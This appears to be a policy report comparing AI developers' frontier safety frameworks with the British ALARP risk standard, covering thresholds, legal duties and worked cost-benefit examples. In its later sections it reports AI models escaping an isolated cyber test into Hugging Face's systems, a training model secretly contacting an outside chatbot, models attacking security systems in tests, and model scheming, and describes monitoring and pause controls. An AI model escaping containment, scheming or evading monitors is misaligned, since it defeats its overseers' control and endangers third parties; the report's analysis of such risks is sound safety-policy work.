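| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Risk from models that reach "critical capability levels" | None for the probability of catastrophe | No general duty to keep reducing risk | Internal governance bodies | The February 2025 version allowed for it |
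| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome | None for the probability of catastrophe | Reduce high risks to moderate before release, and weigh risks against benefits | Senior company leaders | In effect, because "uniquely" depends on what else is available |
| xAI, August 2025 | How often a model answers dangerous requests or is dishonest in tests | Under 1 in 20 for dangerous requests; under 1 in 2 for dishonesty | No general duty to keep reducing risk | xAI staff responsible for each risk | No clear provision |

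xAI's figures look most like a probability cap, but they limit a model's behaviour in tests, and the chance of catastrophe also depends on who sends the requests and how often. If a model answers 1 in 20 dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases a request twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one answer.

An outside review, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One shortcoming of nearly all the policies was that they set no quantitative risk tolerance.

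OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for its newer practices. In November it described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December.

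### Where the duty to reduce risk stops

"Minimize" alone would require OpenAI to reduce risk as far as it could, but "sufficiently" lets the company stop earlier, at a point it chooses. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the current version, promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that the framework generally doesn't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

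The stopping point is clearer in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules. If the residual risk is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI must add safeguards or hold the model back. If the risk is within those levels, after allowing for safety margins, OpenAI may release the model. The company must document why the risk is acceptable, but doesn't have to show that another safeguard would cost too much.

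The safety margins provide some protection. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. But such a margin could shrink as tests improve, like the earlier buffer against an inspector's imprecise readings.

The developers also choose these levels themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Outsiders have questioned how much staff support this process has. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

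Abrahamsen and Aven argue that industry has reason to choose weak limits. Their argument applies to AI developers too, but it is an inference about the developers' motives. Some developers' limits are also tighter than those of the Norwegian oil companies, since OpenAI's Critical threshold delayed a product in 2026.

### Anthropic's move from acceptable risk to a balance of risks and benefits

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made a stronger commitment. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This cap had no numerical value, and it applied whatever other developers did.

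Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and explains why. Society's risk depends on every developer, so if one paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It now presents its most demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry and declines to commit to following them if others do not.

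In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk left after safeguards and explains whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. The policy doesn't specify how to compare them, and the choice of method matters a lot.

In the earlier worked example, the total benefit exceeds society's expected loss at every risk below 1%, so a developer that compared only the totals could justify any of those risks. Comparing totals therefore has the same effect as a cap at 1%, the break-even point. The ALARP test, with a disproportion factor of 1, would require the developer to reduce the risk to 0.25%.

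Without a separate upper limit, a more profitable technology could also justify far more risk. If the benefit in the example were five times as large, the break-even point would rise to 25%. Anthropic hasn't proposed accepting any such risk, and it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. But under its former promise, it couldn't have accepted any risk above the acceptable level, however large the benefit.

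Anthropic relies partly on a public plan, its Frontier Safety Roadmap, to keep improving its safeguards. The roadmap sets "ambitious but achievable" goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and sets new goals when it meets the old ones. In its revision log, Anthropic (2026) reports that by April it had launched ambitious security research projects and completed an internal report on data retention, which met two of its goals. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the continuing projects.

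So the target moves after Anthropic reaches it, unlike a fixed cap. But the goals are not binding, and Anthropic can revise them. It promises only to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because Anthropic has failed to meet it.

Two other provisions resemble parts of ALARP. The first limits how far Anthropic can weaken existing safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It can change the safeguards described in its Risk Reports if it reports the changes, but it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. British regulators similarly resist attempts to save money by removing a safeguard.

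The second provision applies when a competitor adopts a safeguard that significantly reduces risk and Anthropic could do the same at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match or exceed the result. This is a more ambitious target than HSE's standard of recognised good practice. But Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model until it has caught up, and the provision doesn't cover safeguards that no competitor has tried.

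GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It adds that the new policy's overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. That seems fair, because a promise that a company would break under competitive pressure protects nobody when the pressure comes, although it might have discouraged the company from getting into that position.

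### Baselines that can rise together

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, which may be the models that competitors have already released. OpenAI and Anthropic both let competitors' behaviour affect the safeguards they require.

OpenAI's April 2025 announcement, as quoted in *openai says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), covers the case in which another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, but only under four conditions:

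- It must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

Anthropic may argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If it relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

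Competitors' behaviour can also shorten a delay. Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead with a model capable of automating AI research, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what a single release changes. Suppose a competitor's model already has a 1% chance of enabling an attack, and a second model has the same chance. If the second model would help the same attackers in the same way, it adds nothing to the total. But if it has different weaknesses and helps different attackers, the combined risk could be close to 2%. Marginal risk therefore depends on how far one model can substitute for another, and a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to overestimate this.

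The baseline can also move. Suppose developers regard a 10% increase in risk over the riskiest existing model as too small to matter. If the first model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and each new one uses the whole allowance, the tenth model after it has a 1.3% chance, even though every developer has complied with its own rule. OpenAI's third condition limits the size of each adjustment, but not the total of many adjustments by different companies. The standard set by its fourth condition would fall as the competitor's safeguards weakened, if "more protective" means more protective than the competitor.

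The clauses are documented, but this upward spiral is an inference from them. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and it justified its riskiest release of 2026 by citing the strength of its own safeguards, not a competitor's conduct. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal risk is small. Such an admission would let outsiders see the total risk rising but wouldn't stop it.

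### Thresholds that change as models approach them

The best-documented way for thresholds to drift is through policy revisions. Anthropic's records are unusually useful because it publishes its changes and often admits why it made them. This also makes its revisions the most visible, so it may not be the company that has loosened its policy most.

Anthropic's first policy required it to repeat some evaluations every three months and to keep a buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. The buffer was a sixfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic improvements. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. The revised policy extended the interval to six months and replaced the sixfold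 figure with a more general requirement.

Anthropic had plausible reasons for relaxing two of its rules. Three-month deadlines had encouraged rushed testing, and the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer. Anthropic also judged that its lapses posed minimal risk. But it relaxed the rules shortly after failing to meet them in full, and a less precise rule is harder for outsiders to enforce.

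A second change came in May 2025. Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, included security meant to stop people from stealing a model. On 14 May, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 to protect against sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

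Anthropic argued that the change hardly affected the risk. It said the main danger was that many people would gain access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard just before announcing that it had met it. The two claims are compatible. The timing suggests that a deadline influenced the revision, but doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard.

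The clearest case concerns AI that does AI research. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could fully automate entry-level research work would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic would then have to identify in writing the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

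Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole scheme. The current threshold for automated research is much higher. It is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

Anthropic revised the second test in April and again in July. Its policy gives an example with a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. Doubling that pace would mean two years' growth in one, or a factor of 81. Suppose growth would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI brought it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be crossed under the July revision because overall progress would be no faster than before.

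Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady overall pace would be evidence that this isn't happening. The aim is coherent, but it means the company could rely heavily on AI systems to do research without crossing this threshold.

A separate threshold covers some of the gap, so the risk that AI R&D-4 addressed is still in the policy. This threshold applies when AI systems have enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. The recommended standard is a strong argument that they won't, which Anthropic expects to keep meeting but says it can't guarantee. AI R&D-4, by contrast, required a specific document once a model crossed it.

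OpenAI has also narrowed its list of risks. The first version of its framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 version because it considered that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but argued that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The 2025 version didn't loosen everything, since it also made self-improvement a separate tracked category.

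### When developers were stricter than they had to be

The same two companies have also taken expensive precautions. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping to create weapons, although it hadn't confirmed this. It also promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that AI R&D-4 didn't apply.

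In April 2026, Anthropic responded to a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability by releasing the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. The company's present policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so its thresholds did not require this precaution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic delayed wide access by about two months while it prepared safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, then launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June.

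OpenAI had also begun to leave a margin below its thresholds. By December 2025, it was planning as though each new model might pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early the next month, the company found that Astra, a separate model it was developing, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. Events then moved quickly:

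- By 18 August, OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.
- On 28 August, it restarted the large run under new security requirements.
- On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Automatic detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine its reasoning and actions. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

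The new safeguards seem to have made a difference. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. Further safeguards would have to catch the rest. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, the previous model tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

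These results show that risk fell, but not how much remained. OpenAI didn't publish a probability of severe harm for Astra or say what probability would have been too high, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining risk was well below OpenAI's limit or just under it. OpenAI also staged the initial release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got the model first and paying users would follow within days, while only a small group of testers had access to the most powerful cyber abilities.

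OpenAI also may not have fully followed its own rule. The framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped many Astra projects but let some training and evaluation continue under the stricter requirements it was introducing. This complied with the framework if those requirements already met a Critical standard. OpenAI itself judged whether they did, and it released the model 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical.

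The pauses also followed a public failure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring had not been running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. As with the American paper mills, a visible and expensive breach may have prompted the extra caution.

OpenAI did keep adding safeguards after judging them sufficient. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a weakness in the network and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the work did not stop for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a research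 model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These changes reduced risk below a level the company had recently accepted, though again in response to an incident.

Developers have clearly weakened or redefined standards as they approached them in some cases, and held back to their own disadvantage in others. These cases don't show whether the probability of catastrophe is rising towards the accepted limit, which would take comparable estimates over several releases. A series of Anthropic's Risk Reports might eventually provide those estimates if the method stays the same. For now, there is much stronger evidence that standards can be moved than that developers use up a fixed allowance of risk.

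### What the law requires

The European Union and three American states have begun to turn these voluntary policies into legal duties. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for the EU's rules, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The laws share the frameworks' main gap, because none sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or imposes a general duty to keep reducing a risk that is already acceptable.

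The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a cap. Developers that sign it agree to define criteria for acceptable risk, include a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Each developer proposes its own criteria. The Code also calls for a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, so its standard could rise as methods improve, much as British good practice does. But it doesn't require a developer to adopt a further safeguard merely because it would be cheap.

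California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law covers risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Developers still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. Because their commitments are enforceable, they have a reason to keep them but also to promise less, for example by writing "we will try" instead of "we will".

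New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could expose a company that ignores its own policy, but they would find it harder to challenge a weak policy that the company follows.

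New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts and regulators would then have had to decide what was reasonable, a judgment British law has required of employers for decades. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's.

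## Could ALARP work for catastrophic AI risk?

Several researchers have noted that ALARP might suit advanced AI, though none of the proposals below explains in detail how a developer would comply. The duty would fill a gap, since companies' policies and the new laws seldom require a developer to reduce a risk further once it judges the risk acceptable. But ALARP would be hard to apply because the value of preventing a global catastrophe is enormous, nobody can measure the risk well, the industry has few settled standards, and a developer that slows down may fall behind a less careful rival.

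### Who has suggested it

The most direct suggestion that ALARP could work for catastrophic AI risk comes from *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by safety and law researchers at the University of York. Ordinary risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity. They write that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity of that harm "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem because it lets whoever owns the risk go ahead once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

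This short passage comes from a paper about something else and doesn't solve the problem it raises. If the harm is infinite, making it even slightly less likely has infinite value, so no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate. The gross disproportion test works only if someone first puts a finite value on the catastrophe.

Koessler and colleagues describe ALARP as one way to handle risks between an upper and a lower threshold. They think it may encourage continuous risk reduction, but they also report complaints that it is vague, makes people harmfully risk-averse and stifles innovation. They don't recommend it over other criteria that could be used for these risks.

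*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) only lists ALARP among the established techniques that AI developers have mostly not adopted, and it deliberately proposes no solutions. But it describes cost-benefit analysis as "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments". That criticism also applies to the gross disproportion test, which is a weighted form of cost-benefit analysis.

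Di Francesco and colleagues applied ALARP to machine learning in detail, but they studied weld inspection, where an engineer can assign a monetary cost to a missed crack.

### What preventing extinction is worth

Cutting the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 800,000 expected lives among 8 billion people. At £2 million a life, a little less than the value in the fuel-depot example, the reduction is worth £1.6 trillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to adopt a safeguard that achieved this unless it cost more than £16 trillion.

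The £1.6 trillion is £200 for each person alive. Many people in rich countries might pay that to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, but billions of people couldn't afford to. The figure is therefore more than the world's population would pay, and using it means valuing every life at a British price. A regulator that counted only the roughly 70 million people in the UK would get £14 billion.

Some critics doubt that any finite figure is right. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, observe that most human projects have bounded results. A bridge may collapse, but it won't kill a billion people, and its builders can estimate the worst case fairly well. AI development often has no such agreed bound. The best reply for ALARP is to use a deliberately low figure, such as one that counts only the lives of people alive today. If that figure is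 enough to make a safeguard compulsory, nobody needs to settle how much future generations are worth.

Even with so large a loss, the test doesn't require every feasible measure. On these assumptions, preventing certain extinction would be worth £16,000 trillion, so a £1 billion safeguard is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 16 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the safeguard would be compulsory if it lowered the probability by at least 1 in 160 million. Almost any billion-pound safeguard with a credible effect on extinction risk would meet that threshold.

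Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports a lot of spending, without any extra weight on safety. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, consider a package of American government measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction as follows:

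1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, they are worth $646 billion.

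The package passes even though the calculation leaves out foreigners. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that figure, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs. However, the 0.1 and 0.5 point figures are judgements, and the result depends heavily on them.

The same method also limits spending. Shulman and Thornley say that spending $1 trillion on the 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 2, the measure would be compulsory even for the United States alone, because it would cost only about 1.5 times the American benefit.

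They also argue that voters wouldn't let a democratic government impose extreme costs on people alive today for tiny reductions in the risk to humanity's long-term future. An AI version of ALARP could show similar restraint by counting only people alive today and keeping the factor low. When the potential loss is this large, a factor of 10 would rarely change whether an affordable safeguard is required anyway.

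### Whether delay counts as a safeguard

Waiting a year before building a more capable model might reduce risk more than any filter or monitor. Never building it would reduce the risk from that model to zero. If both count as safety measures, and extinction is valued as a £16,000 trillion loss, the duty could become a ban on any model with a credible chance of causing extinction.

The answer depends partly on which costs count. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year delay reduced the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000 but postponed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, or 600,000. The delay would save 800,000 expected lives and lose 600,000, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would narrowly favour it. If the advances would have prevented 5% of deaths, the delay would lose 3 million lives, or 3.75 times the number it was expected to save. A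 developer could then refuse to wait if the disproportion factor were 3, but not if it were 10.

HSE's rules include what a safeguard costs the company, but they don't clearly include the losses to patients whose cures it delays. If an AI regulator left out such losses, it would greatly underestimate the harm from delay. Shulman and Thornley do count them, and warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of technologies that would improve and extend their lives.

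The most practical rule would treat a delay as a safeguard when it serves a defined purpose, such as finishing a security upgrade or repeating a test that gave an unclear result. British nuclear operators already face a version of this rule, since the profit they lose during a shutdown counts towards the cost of the work. HSE relies mainly on the upper limit on risk to decide whether something should be built at all, and an AI regulator could do the same. That would prevent the duty from becoming an accidental ban, but society would still have to decide how dangerous a system it will accept.

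### Estimating what a safeguard achieves

The test also requires an estimate of how much a safeguard would reduce risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports no consensus on which risk modeling methods are best, although the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to use the best ones. Nuclear engineers break a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each, which works when they can list the ways a plant might fail. A general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways, and its errors may be hard to spot. Most research on catastrophic AI risk describes scenarios without giving them probabilities, which makes it hard to decide which safeguards should come first.

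ALARP can sometimes manage with less precision than a cap, however. Suppose a safeguard costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk p, and that V is the value of preventing the catastrophe. With a disproportion factor of g, the safeguard is compulsory if:

p ≥ C / (g × r × V)

If two safeguards act on the same risk, its probability doesn't affect which is the better buy. One that removes 30% of the risk for £10 million is better than one that removes 20% for £20 million, whether the risk is 1% or one in a million. The comparison is harder when one safeguard prevents the theft of a model and the other prevents the model from deceiving its developers, because someone has to judge which danger is greater.

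A ranking doesn't show where to stop, but the formula requires less knowledge of the risk than a cap does. To prove that it complies with a cap, a developer needs an upper bound on the total risk, including dangers nobody has thought of, but a regulator can show that a safeguard is worth having with only a lower bound on the risk it removes. Unknown dangers don't weaken that argument unless the safeguard makes one of them worse, which can happen. Feakins and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback, a common way to reduce harmful output, may also make it more likely to flatter its users.

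The burden of proof complicates this reply, because a developer that refused a safeguard would have to show that the safeguard removes very little risk. A developer could rarely do so, since the potential loss is so large and the risk estimates are so poor. The result might resemble the British nuclear industry, where companies add safeguards because arguing against them is harder. A regulator could reduce the problem by shifting the burden to the developer only after an experiment or another company's experience provides some evidence that the safeguard works.

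### When common practice is poor

British inspectors usually avoid these calculations by checking whether a company follows good practice, but AI has much less established good practice to check against. Feakins and colleagues contrast AI with the car industry, where the international standard ISO 26262 sets graded safety requirements for electronic systems. They see AI developers' own security levels as a possible equivalent, but no comparable standard supports those levels.

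Common practice among developers might also be a bad guide. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), another version of the twelve-company review described earlier, gives a median score of only 18%. Scores may be low partly because the field is young and the criteria come from older fields, and a written policy can omit things that a company does. Still, if a regulator recognised the average policy as good practice, developers could meet the duty without changing much of what it was supposed to improve.

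One reply is that HSE reasons from first principles when a technology is new. A competitor's safeguard is then useful evidence of what is feasible. Once one developer monitors its most capable models using about 20% more computing power, as OpenAI has reported doing, other developers can no longer say such monitoring is impossible. They can argue only that it would be too expensive for them or achieve too little.

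HSE's policy of evaluating best practice before imposing it suits industries where equipment lasts for decades. AI developers may replace a model within months, so if a regulator took two years to evaluate a safeguard, companies would no longer be using the models it was designed to protect. An AI regulator would need to issue provisional standards quickly and correct them often, which requires more technical staff than most regulators have.

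### Losing ground to a rival

If a safeguard makes one developer's model slower or more expensive, customers may move to a more dangerous one. Suppose a developer's model has a 0.10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a safeguard would halve that, and a rival's model carries twice the original risk for the same amount of use. If the safeguard drives away a fifth of the developer's customers to the rival, the risk from those who stay is 0.04%, and the risk from those who leave is another 0.04%. The total falls from 0.10% to 0.08%, less than half the reduction the developer would calculate for its own model. If more than a third of its customers left, the safeguard would raise the total risk.

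Shulman and Thornley describe a related danger in a race between developers. Other things equal, the developers who most underestimate the risk are the most likely to deploy, so a cautious developer that slows down may leave the decision to deploy to a more optimistic one.

But any developer could use this argument, including the most dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates accounted for competitors' expected systems, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. HSE avoids this problem for railways by leaving the government to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars.

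A similar rule could work for AI if the duty applied to every developer that sells in a country, because a customer who left one developer would find the next bound by the same requirement. It wouldn't cover developers that operate only abroad, or models that users can download and run themselves. If a safeguard might shift a lot of use to these alternatives, the regulator rather than the developer would have to assess the resulting risk, because the developer would gain from a finding that this risk justifies omitting the safeguard.

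Competition is a stronger objection to long delays than to most safeguards a developer could add next month. Protecting a model from theft, for example, costs money but needn't make the product less attractive to customers.

### One decision under both rules

Suppose a developer spends £5 billion a year on computing power to run its models, and monitors a sample of their activity for signs of an attack or sabotage. Monitoring all of it would require 5% more computing power, which would cost £250 million a year. The developer estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill a million people, and expects full monitoring to prevent a fifth of such catastrophes. These figures are invented, except for the value of a life, which is again £2 million.

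Under a bare cap of 1 in 1,000, the developer already complies, so it has no reason under the rule to spend £250 million on full monitoring. The developer could even double the risk and still comply, perhaps by giving models more freedom to act without approval. If the estimated risk were 1 in 800 instead, full monitoring would reduce it to exactly 1 in 1,000. The developer would then have to adopt monitoring, or find something cheaper with the same effect, even if this were poor value for money.

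Under the ALARP duty, the developer still compares costs and benefits when its risk is below the cap. Monitoring lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which saves 100 expected lives, worth £200 million. Because monitoring costs 1.25 times this benefit, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 would require it.

The developer should also consider cheaper versions. Suppose monitoring only the riskiest tenth of activity would cost £25 million and prevent 12% of catastrophes, a benefit worth £120 million. That would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test. Extending the monitoring to all activity would cost another £225 million and add £80 million of benefit, so the extra cost would be 2.8 times the extra benefit. Full monitoring would still be required with a disproportion factor of 3, but not with a factor of 2.

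The next table returns to the choice between the present sample and full monitoring, and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Yearly cost | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit | With a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £250 million | £200 million | 1.25 | Compulsory |
| Monitoring takes 20% more computing power | £1 billion | £200 million | 5 | May refuse |
| The yearly risk is 1 in 20,000 | £250 million | £20 million | 12.5 | May refuse |
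| Monitoring prevents 2% of catastrophes | £250 million | £20 million | 12.5 | May refuse |
| Displaced use cancels half the reduction | £250 million | £100 million | 2.5 | Compulsory |
| The catastrophe kills 10 million people | £250 million | £2 billion | 0.125 | Compulsory |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | £250 million | £1.6 trillion | 0.00016 | Compulsory |

The developer can measure the extra computing power fairly accurately. If computing power is scarce, the developer might argue that the true cost is the revenue it gives up, but even if that were £500 million, the ratio would be only 2.5. The probability, the death toll and the effect of monitoring are much less certain. Well-informed people could disagree about any of them by a factor of ten, which is enough to change the conclusion.

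The result depends most on the worst cases. If one in a thousand of these catastrophes killed everyone, the average death toll would rise from 1 million to about 9 million, and the benefit of monitoring would rise to about £1.8 billion. A developer could therefore change the result by deciding that extinction was too speculative to include.

A reviewer could still reach a verdict without exact figures. With a factor of 3, full monitoring is compulsory if it saves at least 42 expected lives a year. A reviewer who accepts the death toll of a million and the one-fifth reduction only has to judge whether the yearly risk is above about 1 in 4,800. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 3,000 can therefore agree that the monitoring is compulsory.

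### What a workable version would need

AI developers' closest current equivalent to an ALARP demonstration is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so a system just inside the limit of acceptable risk could have a sound safety case. An ALARP case would also have to claim that no other safeguard is reasonably practicable. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers in older safety-critical fields often have to show something like this before release.

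The duty would still need a cap above it, set by someone outside the company. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to show that they meet it. American nuclear operators, for example, must keep the risk of reactor failure below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French threshold is ten times stricter. In AI safety cases, by contrast, developers usually try to show that they meet a level they chose themselves.

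Outside control without a stated limit is a poor substitute. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. A developer then can't tell how much safer its model needs to be. ARI proposes minimum federal standards for developers' safety frameworks, which would at least make the requirements public.

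A record of the measures a developer considered and rejected would be cheaper to introduce. Feakins and colleagues recommend hazard logs, which track each danger and what the company is doing about it, and note that developers already publish much of the needed information in reports on their models. As an example of risk reduction, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on a training method. The method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the remainder as residual risk, but under ALARP it would also have to record in its log what could reduce that risk further, what doing so would cost and why it decided against it.

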